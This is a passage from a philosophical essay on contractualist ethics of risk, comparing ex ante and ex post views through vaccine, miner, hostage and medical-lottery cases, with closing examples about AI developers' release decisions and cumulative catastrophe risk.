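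Real risks also vary from person to person. Endörfer points out that Frick breaks his vaccine cases down into individual gambles with equal risks, and that we can't do this for the routine activities Endörfer discusses, because some people are more exposed than others. Unequal risks don't have to defeat the argument. If a policy gives one person a one-in-a-million risk and another a one-in-a-thousand risk, and the benefit outweighs the risk for both, we can still tell each of them that we did what was best for her. We can't say this to everyone if the gamble is bad for even one person.

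### What we can say to a child who is dying

Suppose we choose Vaccine 2 for the million and Clara is one of the thousand or so children who die. She could complain that Vaccine 1 would have saved her life, and that no other child would have lost anything comparable if we had used it. We reply that Vaccine 2 was the better choice for her when we had to choose. She might answer that this is little comfort, since the gamble gave her only a chance of a benefit she never received.

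If Clara had been the only patient and had died of the same bad luck, most people would say that her doctor made the right choice and did not wrong her. The Clara who dies among a million had exactly the same odds, so her doctors can justify their choice to her in the same way. She could add only that they knew some child would die. But they didn't know it would be her, and the 9.99 already includes the chance that it would be. If they had also counted the certainty of *someone's* death, they would have given weight to a danger that was not hers, and she would have lost the use of her leg as a result.

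An ex post contractualist can accept all of this and still object. The doctors have shown that they chose sensibly on Clara's behalf, but not why they could adopt a policy that was bound to kill children so that others could keep the use of a leg. Scanlon argued in 1982 that fair odds do not obviously remove the grounds for complaint of people in the position Clara is now in.

Steuwer develops an answer to this for Frick's side. Before the act, we can't point to anyone who has this undiscounted complaint. If the vaccine fails at random, "the child who will die" is one child in some possible outcomes and another child in others. Treating "the child who will die" as one person with a complaint combines the misfortunes of many different children. Once Clara is dying, she is a real person with a real loss, but by then we are no longer choosing a vaccine. This answer also gives ex ante contractualists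 a reason to consult people at the earlier moment, which Fried had argued they lacked. We have to justify what we do, and we have to act before anyone knows how it will turn out.

We can't always judge a policy by each person's prospects at the earliest possible moment, or we could make almost any sacrifice acceptable by drawing lots for it first. Frick rules this out with his Decomposition Test, which requires that each later step of a policy also be justifiable to each person when we take it.

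### Scanlon's change of mind

Scanlon, who credited a draft of Frick's article, accepted part of this view in 2013. In Scanlon (2013), *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, he was defending his account of responsibility, which rests on the value to people of having a choice about what happens to them, against an apparent counterexample from Alex Voorhoeve. Stemplowska had suggested a reply to the counterexample. Scanlon concluded that the problem was how contractualists deal with risk. Departing from his earlier work, he argued that we should sometimes consider the risk of harm ex ante instead of ex post.

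By saying "sometimes," Scanlon concedes only that ex post complaints are not always the ones to compare. This leaves room for cases in which they are, so a contractualist who cites him in support of the ex ante Pareto principle would be claiming more than he concedes.

### Identified lives and the limits of contractualism

The seven steps apply only when some option is best for everyone. In many decisions about risk, an option that is better for some people's prospects is worse for others', and in these cases critics accuse ex ante contractualists of favouring identified victims over statistical ones.

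Frick imagines a miner trapped underground, who will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. With the same money we could make the mine safer for 100 other miners, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. We can expect the rescue to save one life and the safety work to save two. Frick thinks we should rescue the trapped miner. Suppose there were only one other miner, Bob. Clearly we should save a man from certain death before we reduce Bob's risk by two percentage points. But each of the 100 miners has the same claim as Bob, and contractualists don't add claims together. So the trapped miner has the strongest claim, about fifty times as strong as anyone else's.

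This reply to the charge of bias is better than it may sound. The trapped miner gets priority because we can do far more for him than for any other single person, not because we know his name or have seen his face on television. Rüger objects that this defends priority for identified people only in the narrow class of cases where they have stronger claims than everyone else. That seems right, but this narrow priority is also much easier to defend than a general preference for identifiable victims.

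In his chapter *Treatment versus Prevention in the Fight against HIV/AIDS*, Frick considers a real decision of this sort. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler had asked whether anything could morally justify spending a limited budget on antiretroviral drugs for people who already have AIDS if prevention would save more lives overall. An ex ante contractualist can answer yes, because a patient who will die without the drugs has much more at stake than someone whose risk of infection would fall slightly with prevention.

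Frick also accuses his opponents of aggregating. He says that an ex post contractualist who prefers to make the mine safer does so because she lets the presence of 100 people at risk strengthen the complaint of whoever turns out to die. Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist doesn't have to treat the two expected deaths as certain. The chance that at least two miners would die because the safety work wasn't done is only about 60 percent, so she might well rescue the trapped man instead. Rüger also argues that if small risks do add up to a death, one miner suffers the whole of it, whereas nobody suffers the sum of a thousand people's headaches. So even if this is aggregation, it isn't the kind that contractualists set out to avoid.

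Frick faces a harder problem when there are 1,000 other miners. Rescuing the trapped man would then lead to twenty expected deaths, but he still has the strongest claim. Frick admits that the ex ante view goes too far here, and that at some number of expected deaths, perhaps more or fewer than twenty, we should let the trapped man die. He concludes that contractualism is not the whole of morality and needs other principles alongside it, including one that considers the total loss of life from a decision.

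John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering public health. The paradox, named after the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, is a conflict between saving the greatest number and saving those most at risk. John thinks ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not all, and that it may not provide a complete ethics of risk.

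Rüger finds Frick's appeal to other principles too convenient. Scanlon had already limited his theory to what we owe to each other, and Frick now appeals to other principles even within those limits. An ex post contractualist could likewise say that we ought in principle to choose Vaccine 1, but that a million paralysed legs are too much to accept to save a thousand lives. If each side may appeal to total harms and benefits whenever its own theory gives an unwelcome answer, both theories become hard to test against cases.

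The extra principle, a concern for total well-being, never counts against a policy that improves every person's prospects, because such a policy also raises the expected total. Frick can use the principle to restrain his view when many people would lose a great deal for the sake of one, but not to protect anyone from a gamble that is good for each person taken alone.

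## The argument that certain but unidentified victims keep their full complaint

A person may be unlikely to die either because probably nobody will die, or because someone certainly will but it could easily be somebody else. Ex ante contractualists discount her complaint equally in both cases. Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, argues that we should discount it only for the chance that nobody will die. On this view, if an option is certain to kill someone, the victim has a full complaint against it, even though we don't know who she is.

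### Dust, Wheel and Guns

Steuwer sets out Otsuka's argument as a sequence of cases. In each, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is approaching the midwestern United States, and the government has two ways to stop it from killing millions of people. One will cause Bob Johnson, a resident of Boca Raton, Florida, to lose a leg. The other will endanger the forty million residents of California, in a way that differs from case to case.

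- Dust: a cloud of dust will drift over California and kill exactly one person, who has a genetic predisposition. We don't know who has it.
- Wheel: a giant roulette wheel in the sky will spin at random and drop a ball that kills exactly one Californian. Nothing yet determines whom it will hit.
- Guns: a gun in the sky points at each Californian, and each gun has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing.

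Each Californian runs the same one-in-forty-million risk in all three cases. Suppose that dying counts as a loss of 10 and losing a leg as a loss of 2, roughly as on Rüger's scale. Each Californian then has an ex ante complaint of 0.00000025, and Bob has a complaint of 2, so on the ex ante view we should spare Bob's leg and let a Californian die.

Otsuka and Steuwer both think this is the wrong answer in Dust. But contractualists can't correct it by adding up forty million tiny complaints, because the same method would let the World Cup viewers outweigh Jones. Otsuka instead points out that one living person in Dust will suffer the whole of a death, whereas nobody suffers the sum of the viewers' disappointments. We can't name this person as we can name Bob, but we can refer to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition". That person's complaint is against certain death, so it counts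 as 10 against Bob's 2.

Otsuka's argument depends mostly on the step from Dust to Wheel. An ex ante contractualist can accept the verdict on Dust, as Steuwer does, because somebody already has the gene and the dust would be certain to kill that person. In Wheel, nobody faces more than a one-in-forty-million risk until the wheel spins. Otsuka thinks we should still choose the option in which Bob loses his leg. If he is right, it matters only that there will be a victim, not whether there is yet any fact about who it will be. Steuwer thinks traffic deaths, building accidents and falling aircraft are more like Wheel than Dust, so without this step Otsuka's argument would hardly apply to most everyday risks.

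Steuwer resists the step in two ways. First, the government would spare the Californians by not spinning the wheel, so nobody could ever tell Bob for whose sake he is losing his leg. Second, suppose we spin the wheel and the ball hits a woman called Maria. Before the spin, Maria would not have been allowed to save herself from so small a risk by making Bob lose his leg. We expect people to call an ambulance for a stranger even though there is a tiny chance that it will skid and kill the caller. Since Maria was not entitled to put herself ahead of Bob, she can hardly complain that an impartial government didn't put her ahead of him either.

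This reply is strong, but it relies on what Maria had to accept when she considered only her own risk. Otsuka could answer that one person who accepts such a risk for Bob's sake will almost certainly be fine, while a government that imposes it on forty million people in Wheel is certain to kill somebody.

In Guns, unlike Wheel, it is possible that nobody dies. The probability that at least one Californian dies is 63 percent, that at least two die 26 percent, and that at least three die 8 percent. If victims had a full complaint only when a death was certain, as Moreau holds, Guns would be a completely different kind of case from Wheel. Steuwer, following a similar argument of Otsuka's, thinks that can't be right. If a coin toss will harm A on heads and B on tails, someone is certain to suffer unless the coin lands on its edge. That remote possibility should hardly change what we may do.

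So we should reduce the victim's complaint in proportion. In Guns the reduced complaint is 63 percent of 10, or 6.3, which still outweighs Bob's 2. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, defends a general rule of this kind. For each option, we find the strongest complaint that anyone would have in each possible outcome and weight it by that outcome's probability. We then choose the option for which these weighted complaints have the smallest sum.

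A rule based only on the strongest complaint gives no weight to further deaths. The philosopher Victor Tadros welcomes this, because he thinks an option that is certain to kill one person is worse than one with a 25 percent chance of killing nobody, a 50 percent chance of killing one person and a 25 percent chance of killing two. Steuwer replies that a death is just as bad for the person who dies when others die too. If he is right, ex post contractualists have to either count expected deaths, which looks like aggregation, or accept that a second victim matters less than the first.

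### Deciding as we would with full information

In all three cases, the Californians run a risk for Bob's benefit and gain nothing themselves. The ex ante Pareto principle therefore doesn't apply, and a supporter of Vaccine 2 could accept Otsuka's verdicts without giving up the principle. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the principle directly.

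In one example, two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger called Teresa gives them medicine. She can produce only one of two medicines, and both boys will get it. The first will leave both with considerably impaired vision, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The second will leave one boy fully sighted and the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. Each boy is equally likely to have either outcome, so his prospect with the second medicine is worth 0.825. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, Teresa should choose the second medicine.

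Teresa could then tell each boy that she had weighed his possible gains and losses just as his own guardian would have. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve object that this guardian is badly informed. Suppose Teresa knew that Adam would be the lucky one, but Bill's guardian didn't and consented to the gamble. She couldn't justify the choice to Bill by citing that consent. In the original case she doesn't know which boy will lose, but she does know that one of two fully informed guardians would object, and that she would side with that guardian.

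They conclude that if we know we would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, we should rank them that way now. They regard this as a requirement of rationality. It is weaker than the usual assumption that we should maximise expected value, because it applies only when full information would always lead to the same ranking.

Teresa sides with the unlucky boy because she gives extra weight to people who are worse off. A contractualist who looked only at the size of each person's loss would disagree with her, since the lucky boy would lose 0.2 if she treated them equally and the unlucky boy would lose only 0.15 if she didn't. When the unlucky person dies, though, the size of the loss is enough to justify siding with that person.

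Suppose a virus will kill ten children unless they are vaccinated. Vaccine 1 would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. A new vaccine would leave nine of them in full health but fail to save the tenth, who has a gene that we can't detect. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, Vaccine 1 gives each child a prospect worth 8. Each child has a one-in-ten chance of being the one with the gene, so the new vaccine gives each a prospect worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. Every child's guardian would therefore choose the new vaccine.

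Suppose we learned that Ann had the gene. She would lose 8 if we used the new vaccine, and each of the other nine would lose 2 if we used Vaccine 1, so we should use Vaccine 1. The same would be true if we learned that any of the others had it. So we already know what we would do with full information, and according to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve we should do it now.

This argument is hard to resist because ex ante contractualists agree with each of the ten verdicts, since the two views no longer differ once we know who the victim is. The ex ante contractualist has to explain why she should choose a vaccine now when she knows that she would reject it if she learned who the victim was, whoever that was.

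Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument doesn't apply where only one person is at risk or where everyone shares the same fate. The table compares four situations in which each child has a one-in-ten risk of death, so each child's prospect is worth 9.

| Who is at risk | Chance that someone dies | Would full information always favour Vaccine 1? |
|---|---|---|
| One child alone | 10 percent | No. If she would survive, we would use the new vaccine. |
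| Ten children, exactly one of whom will die | 100 percent | Yes. |
| Ten children with independent risks | 65 percent | No. There is a 35 percent chance that all of them would survive. |
| Ten children who will all live or all die | 10 percent | No. They would probably all survive. |

The principle therefore doesn't strictly apply to Frick's Vaccine 2 either. There is a tiny chance that all of the million children would survive with it, and if we knew that they would, we would use it. This is like the chance that the coin lands on its edge, and it would be strange if it mattered. But to extend the principle to Vaccine 2, an opponent has to add something like Rüger's rule about expected strongest complaints. With ten independent risks, the expected strongest complaint against the new vaccine would be 65 percent of 8, or 5.2, which is still well above 2. A defender of Vaccine 2 can reject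 this rule without being irrational.

The number of children makes no difference to the argument as long as exactly one of them will die. If there were a million, each child's prospect with the new vaccine would be 9.99999, and we would still have to paralyse a million legs to save one life. That is very hard to accept, but the difficulty doesn't come from the demand for full information. If we knew that Ann had the gene, both ex ante and ex post contractualists would have to save her even though a million legs would be paralysed, because neither view allows us to add up the harms to different children. They could avoid this only by appealing to some further principle, as Frick does.

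### Can a lost chance count for something?

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave their opponents one possible reply. Some philosophers think it is less unfair for one person to do worse than another if the worse-off person had a fair chance of doing better. If so, a full description of what happens to Ann would include her having had a nine-in-ten chance of being fine. An ex ante contractualist could then say that the outcome we are choosing differs from the one we would reject with full information, because with full information we would be giving Ann a vaccine we knew would fail her.

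This shifts the dispute to how much the lost chance is worth to Ann. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the chance does not make up at all for the well-being she has lost, though it may count towards her having been treated fairly. It would have to count for a great deal to outweigh the difference between complaints of 8 and 2. They add that a chance may contribute less to fairness when, like Ann's, it only reflects our ignorance.

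They take more seriously the objection that competent adults might ask for the gamble, which they think matters if the decision-maker is acting as those adults' agent. A doctor shouldn't advise a woman to have a screening test that is bad for her in expectation. But a public body also has to consider justice between people, so it shouldn't treat a small expected gain for everyone as decisive. Their example is the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, which in 2009 recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the benefits.

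Teresa owns the medicine, so she doesn't interfere with any choice the adults have a right to make if she gives them the safer medicine. That seems right about a stranger offering help, but much less clear about someone who wants to expose people to a new danger. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's cases don't involve imposing harm, and people may have more say over risks that others create for them than over gifts.

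### Victims in opaque boxes

Rüger tries to show that it can't matter whether we know who the victims are. In Frick's Vaccine 3, we know which 1,000 children the vaccine will fail. In Rüger's variant, Vaccine 3\*, we have tested every child and found that the vaccine will fail exactly 1,000, but our computer broke down before we could match the results to names. Each child's prospect is then 9.99, as with Vaccine 2, so by the single-child argument Frick has to permit Vaccine 3\* while forbidding Vaccine 3.

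To show that this is implausible, Rüger adds Vaccine 3\*\*, which will fail 1,000 different children, whose names are also unknown. We have no reason to prefer either vaccine, so we pick Vaccine 3\* at random. Before we administer it, we recover the names of the children it will fail. Rüger thinks we clearly shouldn't switch to Vaccine 3\*\*, since nothing about the vaccines has changed and we would be holding a second lottery to benefit the children who lost the first.

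This is less clear than he suggests. If we refuse to switch, we have to tell 1,000 children we can name that we won't give them a vaccine that would almost certainly save them, to protect other children from a 0.1 percent risk each. Many people would want to switch. Yet if we do switch, which group of children dies can depend on which database the technicians repair first, and that does seem arbitrary.

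Rüger's other case is stronger. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. Zeta's box is made of ordinary glass and the other 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at Zeta's box and kills her, or shoots at the other 25, where the cracking glass will permanently disfigure the people inside and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everybody. Zeta's complaint is 10 and nobody else's is more than 0.5, so any contractualist will save her.

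If the boxes are instead opaque, neither you nor the hostages know who is in the weak one, and each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. If the villain shoots at the weak box, each hostage's prospect is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. Letting the villain kill the person in the weak box is therefore in every hostage's interest, so on the ex ante view you should let him.

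Frick can't use his distinction between the luckless and the doomed to avoid this result, because there is someone we know will die, the person in the weak box. He also can't say that, because one of the hostages is already in that box, they don't really have a 1 in 26 chance. His argument for vaccinating children without an expensive genetic test relies on chances of the same sort.

Rüger objects that the ex ante view brings in the aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid. The algebra supports him. With n hostages, shooting at the weak box gives each an expected loss of 10/n, and shooting at the other boxes gives each an expected loss of 0.5(n − 1)/n. The hostages should therefore prefer that someone dies whenever 0.5(n − 1) is greater than 10, which is how a utilitarian would compare n − 1 disfigurements with one death. The two options are tied at 21 hostages. From 22 on, the ex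 ante view implies that we should let the person in the weak box die, even though no disfigured hostage is worse off because more hostages are disfigured.

An ex ante contractualist will reply, as she did in the flu vaccine case, that the numbers matter only because they affect each person's own chances. The more hostages there are, the less likely any one of them is to be in the weak box.

This defence is weaker here because only our inability to see into the boxes turns a conflict between people into a choice each person makes for herself. Steuwer illustrates this with a doctor who has to give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease x and the other has disease y, but the doctor doesn't know which has which. Their interests coincide if she thinks of them as Deborah and Eric, since each is equally likely to have either disease, but conflict if she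 thinks of them as the patient with x and the patient with y. She knows that her decision will be good for one of them and bad for the other, and Steuwer thinks she shouldn't deceive herself about that.

### Ann and the one who will die

Steuwer adapted the doctor's case from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, who thinks it reveals a gap in the ex ante Pareto principle. In *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017), Mahtani argued that a person's prospects can depend on how we pick her out. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020), she traces the problem to a puzzle from the logician Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus, without knowing that both were the planet Venus. They could therefore think that Hesperus was in some place without thinking that Phosphorus was there.

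In her own example, a doctor called Penelope is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of a medicine they both need. Reception tells Penelope that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones is late, but she doesn't know which of them is Alice. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient and half a dose is worth 4.

If whoever arrived first gets the whole dose, Alice and Belinda each have an expected benefit of 5. If the dose is split, each has an expected benefit of 4, so giving it all to the first arrival is better for both in expectation. But Ms Smith, who arrived first, would then get 10 and Ms Jones would get 0, so that policy is much worse for Ms Jones. Alice and Belinda are the same two people as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, yet the policy is in everyone's interest under one pair of names and not under the other.

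The same thing happens with the ten children. If we think of the child with the gene simply as Ann, her prospect is 9 with the new vaccine and 8 with Vaccine 1. If we think of her as the child with the gene, her prospect with the new vaccine is 0. We can't apply the ex ante Pareto principle until we say which description to use.

Mahtani shows that the principle turns into utilitarianism if we count an option as better for everyone whenever it is better for everyone under at least one set of descriptions. Suppose six people would get 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 under some policy, and that someone has rolled a die where we can't see it. We can describe six people by matching each of them to a different person for each number on the die. The first is whoever is first on our list if the die shows 1, whoever is second if it shows 2, and so on. Under these descriptions, each person has a prospect of 2,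 the average. So whatever raises the total raises everybody's prospect under some set of descriptions. On this version of the principle, we should leave Jones in the transmitter room if there are enough viewers.

Mahtani prefers to count an option as better for everyone only if it is better under every set of descriptions. The principle then no longer supports the new vaccine, which is worse for the child with the gene, and no longer requires us to let the person in the weak box die. It still applies when everyone will share the same fate, because the description then makes no difference to anyone's prospects.

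The descriptions based on the die look contrived, but that does not justify allowing only ordinary names. We can give a name to whoever fits a description, and we might know far more about that person than about someone whose ordinary name we have heard. Mahtani also rejects using whichever description is most relevant, because deciding what is relevant takes a moral judgment, and the principle was supposed to rest only on concern for each person's prospects.

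Contractualists needn't worry about that last point, since their theory already relies on many moral judgments. But they need one that supports the ex ante view, and it is hard to see why, when we are deciding what to do to a child, her name should matter more than the gene that will kill her. Suikkanen likewise objects that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about identity. The ex ante contractualist has a stronger case when the outcome is still open, as in Wheel, because then it is doubtful that "the one who will die" refers to anyone yet.

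Philosophers still debate the puzzle. Johan Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk argue in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025) that it has a solution that saves the principle.

### What we could find out at a reasonable cost

Frick replies, as he did about the expensive genetic test, that our justification need only reflect what we can reasonably be expected to find out. Rüger points out that if we may act on each child's chances when it is expensive to learn who will die, we may surely do so when it is impossible. Frick's reply therefore supports letting the person in the weak box die instead of helping us avoid it.

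But the reply makes good sense for ordinary vaccines, which are the best evidence against giving unknown victims a full complaint. Steuwer imagines a disease that would leave all forty million Californians limping for two months, and a vaccine against it that carries a one-in-four-million risk of death. We should expect the vaccine to kill about ten people, but nearly everyone would still permit it. Suppose it kills by an allergic reaction to which the victims are already predisposed. They are then in the same position as the victim in Dust, and no one's limp is remotely as bad as a death. So if we accept Otsuka's verdict on Dust and refuse to aggregate, we have to withhold the vaccine.

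The ex ante view also explains how hard we should look for these ten people. If we found them, we could leave them unvaccinated. If people would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, each Californian would pay $2.50 for a test that removed the vaccine's one-in-four-million risk. A cheaper test would be in everybody's interest, while a much more expensive one would cost each person more than it was worth to her.

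The opaque boxes are different because knowing who is in the weak box doesn't let us spare that person without harm to the others. Suppose we could look inside at no cost. Frick's appeal to the cost of information would then give us no excuse for not looking, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that someone who could easily have found out can't plead ignorance afterwards. But if we look and find Zeta, say, in the weak box, we'll have to save her and let the villain disfigure the others. A policy of looking therefore gives each hostage a prospect of 9.52, while not looking gives each 9.62, so all 26 have reason to ask us to keep the boxes shut.

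So a duty to look can't be based on the hostages' prospects, and Frick would need another basis for adding it to his view. An ex ante contractualist could also deny the duty. If all 26 hostages understood the situation and begged us not to look, it would be hard to insist, for their sake, that we look. But one of them is in the weak box, and she would withdraw her request if she found out.

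## Policies that favour everyone at first and sacrifice someone later

The hostages who beg us not to look are asking for a policy that one of them would oppose if she knew how it would affect her. Suikkanen calls policies of this kind ex ante rules. Everyone has reason to welcome such a rule when we adopt it, but it later helps some people and greatly burdens others. Scanlon's worry about these rules in 1998 was his reason for rejecting the ex ante view at the time.

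### A lottery for medical experiments

Suppose a country of ten million people considers a rule under which doctors pick one citizen by lottery and perform a lethal experiment on that person, willing or not. The results will let them save 1,000 people from a fatal disease, and nobody knows yet who will catch it. The rule gives each citizen a one-in-ten-million chance of dying in the experiment, but lowers her risk of dying from the disease by one in 10,000, a thousand times as much. If there is no other way to get the knowledge, nobody has an ex ante complaint against the rule, and everyone has one against not adopting it.

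Frick avoids this conclusion with his Decomposition Test, which requires that we be able to justify every stage of a policy to each person at the time we carry it out. Suppose the doctors draw Rosa's name. If a life is worth 10, she will lose 10 in the experiment, while any other citizen will lose 0.001 in expectation if the doctors let her go. They must therefore let her go. The same would be true of anyone they drew, so the rule fails the test at its second stage.

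The test works here because the people who would gain from the experiment are still unidentified. If the 1,000 patients were already in hospital and certain to die without the treatment, each would have as strong a complaint as Rosa. A contractualist who lets numbers break ties would then have to allow the experiment. Kamm's ambulance driver, who can brake for a pedestrian only by letting five patients die, raises the same difficulty. As Ashford and Mulgan note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, not braking means asking one particular pedestrian to give up her life, but the five patients are particular people too.

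To protect Rosa in the hospital case, contractualists need an objection that does not depend on how much she stands to lose. Suikkanen points out that Scanlon includes lack of control over one's own body among the reasons for rejecting a principle. Unlike the patients, Rosa can raise this objection. It would also count against the original lottery, so the timing of what we learn may be only part of what is wrong with the lottery.

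### Vaccines and miners

Vaccine 2 passes the test. At each stage, when we choose, manufacture and inject it, every child still has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed. By the time it proves ineffective for a child, we can no longer do anything to save her. Vaccine 3 fails the test at the first stage, because we already know which children we would be leaving to die.

But suppose that before the injections begin, a laboratory discovers which 1,000 children Vaccine 2 will not work for. If the factory can still switch to Vaccine 1, the test requires the switch, for the same reason that contractualists prefer Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. If the factory has already used up its capacity, there is no other vaccine to give, so nobody can object to the injections. Whether a million children lose the use of a leg may therefore depend on whether the laboratory reports before the factory uses up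 its capacity.

Frick's trapped miner raises the same issue. Suppose a company knows that a shaft will collapse on one of its 100 miners during the year. It can afford either to rescue him or to install equipment that will lower every miner's risk of dying in some other accident by two percentage points. In January, each miner has a 1 percent chance of needing the rescue, so the equipment is better for all of them, and the company may buy it. If the company still has the money when the shaft collapses in June, it must spend it on the rescue, because the trapped man has by far the strongest claim. All 100 miners therefore have reason to ask the company to buy the equipment before it learns who will need rescuing.

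An ex ante contractualist can defend this difference. The company would be refusing to rescue someone in June, but not in January. Similarly, we let a town choose how many ambulances to buy, but not whether to send an idle one to an emergency. Still, anyone who wants to carry out a policy that the test would later forbid has a motive to commit the money early and irreversibly.

### Passing at the start and failing later

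The Decomposition Test conflicts with the ex ante Pareto principle. The medical lottery gives every citizen a better prospect than she would have without it, so according to the principle we should adopt it, yet according to the test we should not. An ex ante contractualist can reply that the lottery is not a real option. Everyone knows that the doctors would have to release whomever they drew, so adopting the rule would not save anybody. On this view, we should use the principle to compare only policies that we are permitted to carry out to the end.

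This reply is consistent, but it makes the principle less useful. We can no longer conclude that a policy is permissible just from the fact that it was best for each person when we had to choose, because we first have to check every later stage.

People do seem to change their minds in the way the test requires. In the laboratory experiment in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018), the most common pattern was to choose beforehand the option that was fair in prospect and switch afterwards to the one that was fair in outcome. Andreoni and colleagues consider two explanations. The subjects' preferences may be inconsistent over time, or the subjects may follow moral rules under which changing one's mind is not inconsistent. Frick needs an explanation of the second kind. The experiment is evidence that such reversals are common, but not that they are justified.

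### Reasons not to find out

Doctors could also satisfy the test by never learning who receives the lethal drug. Suppose they put it in one of ten million identical flu injections and study what happens. Each injection carries a one-in-ten-million risk of death and a much larger expected benefit, so every step passes. Many people would still call this murder. Ex ante contractualists who agree have to object to the secret use of people's bodies, because the test does not rule out the experiment.

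On the ex ante view, not knowing who will be harmed can also excuse us from helping. In a case from Reibetanz Moreau that Suikkanen discusses, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only you can remove it, but you are weak and the weather is bad, so removing it will give you pneumonia. If you stay in bed, one labourer will suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia. On this view, each labourer can complain only about a 1 percent risk of that injury. That complaint is a tenth as strong as yours about getting pneumonia, so you may stay in bed.

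Suppose a neighbour is going to telephone to tell you whose plot the mine is in. You have a reason to unplug the phone, because if you answer, you will know of a particular person who will suffer ten times as much as you would, and you will have to go.

The ex ante view has difficulty supporting the natural claim that you owe it to the labourers to answer the phone. If you answer, you will end up with pneumonia whichever name you hear, while each labourer will be spared only a 1 percent risk. Your complaint against having to answer is ten times as strong as any labourer's complaint against your not answering, so you may unplug the phone. The Decomposition Test does not help, since you can justify unplugging the phone to everyone at the time. This case is worse for the ex ante view than the opaque boxes, where the hostages preferred that we not look. Here the labourers all want you to find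 out and the call itself is free, yet on the ex ante view you may still refuse.

Steuwer's version of the ex ante view removes the temptation to avoid learning who will suffer. He would give "the labourer whose plot contains the mine" a full complaint before anyone knows who that is, so if there is already a fact about who will suffer, we gain nothing by not learning it. If there is no such fact yet, there is nothing to learn. But his view then has the same problem as Otsuka's with vaccines that kill through an undetectable allergy.

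An AI developer could face a similar temptation. Suppose detailed tests would show that a new model will give fatal advice to people with one rare illness. Without the tests, everyone faces a small risk, which each person may have reason to accept. The tests would let the developer identify the people who would almost certainly die. If the developer could easily protect those people, testing would be in everyone's interest. But if it could protect them only by cancelling the release, a developer who wanted to go ahead would prefer a test that estimated the number of deaths without showing who would die.

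### Risks that add up

A series of acts can also be objectionable even though each act is acceptable on its own. Suppose an AI developer plans fifty releases, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would kill everybody. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all fifty is 0.99 to the power of 50, or 60.5 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is 39.5 percent. A regulator who permitted every release with a risk of 1 percent or less would permit all fifty.

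In Dougherty's puzzle, a small risk is also repeated, but each poisoned patient faces it only once. Here the same people bear the risk every time, so each person's chance of dying rises to 39.5 percent. An ex ante contractualist can object on behalf of each of them without appealing to an unknown victim.

Most of the philosophical debate concerns cases like Dougherty's. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar observes that it seems permissible to keep preventing headaches instead of averting small risks of death, even when we know that some people will die as a result. Kirkpatrick argues in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* that the two claims Dougherty thought inconsistent are compatible. Even if he is right, a defence of exposing each of many people to a small risk once would not extend to exposing the same people to it many times. Work on how risks combine continues in *The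 Moral Evaluation of Repeated Risks* (2025) and Sridharan's *The Composition of Risk* (2025).

Some philosophers deny that risks add up as probabilities do. On the "normic" theory, the risk of an event depends on how abnormal it would be rather than how probable it is, so fifty equally abnormal disasters may be no riskier together than one. *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (Smith 2026) argues that a revised version of this theory can partly answer critics who hold that risks add up. The theory may capture something about how we ordinarily talk about risk, but it is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to accept a 39.5 percent chance of death.

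Whether the series is a bad gamble also depends on how much people gain from it. Suppose a life without any releases is worth 10, and any one release alone would raise this to 10.15. The expected value with one release is 0.99 × 10.15, or about 10.05, so each release looks worthwhile. But later releases may largely repeat the benefits of earlier ones. If all fifty together raise the value of a life only to 14, the expected value of the series is 0.605 × 14, or about 8.5, and everyone would have better prospects with no releases.

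The developer wrongly judges each release as if it were the only one. It should compare each release with stopping just before it, counting the benefits people already have. A release then passes only if 0.99 times the value of a life after it exceeds the value of a life before it. If all fifty releases pass, 0.99^50 times the final value must exceed the original 10, so the series is a good gamble for everyone.

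This guarantee no longer holds when a release benefits only some people. Suppose each release would save a different dying patient and do nothing for anyone else. The patient's complaint against withholding it is nearly 10, while everyone else's complaint against the release is 1 percent of 10, or 0.1. By the strongest-complaint rule, the developer must make all fifty releases. The policy saves fifty people and gives everyone a 39.5 percent chance of being killed. Nobody would have welcomed it beforehand, since each person had only a minute chance of being one of the fifty. Suikkanen makes the same point about always rescuing trapped miners instead of preventing accidents, since the risks that result from all the rescues add up over each miner's life.

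Contractualists have their own reason to judge AI releases as one policy. As Suikkanen stresses, the principles they assess cover whole ranges of cases. If a principle lets developers release a system whenever the risk is 1 percent, we have to justify it to each person in light of all the releases it permits. That includes other companies' releases, since ten releases from each of five developers carry the same total risk as fifty from one. If we judged each release separately, a developer could make a dangerous project permissible by dividing it into enough parts.

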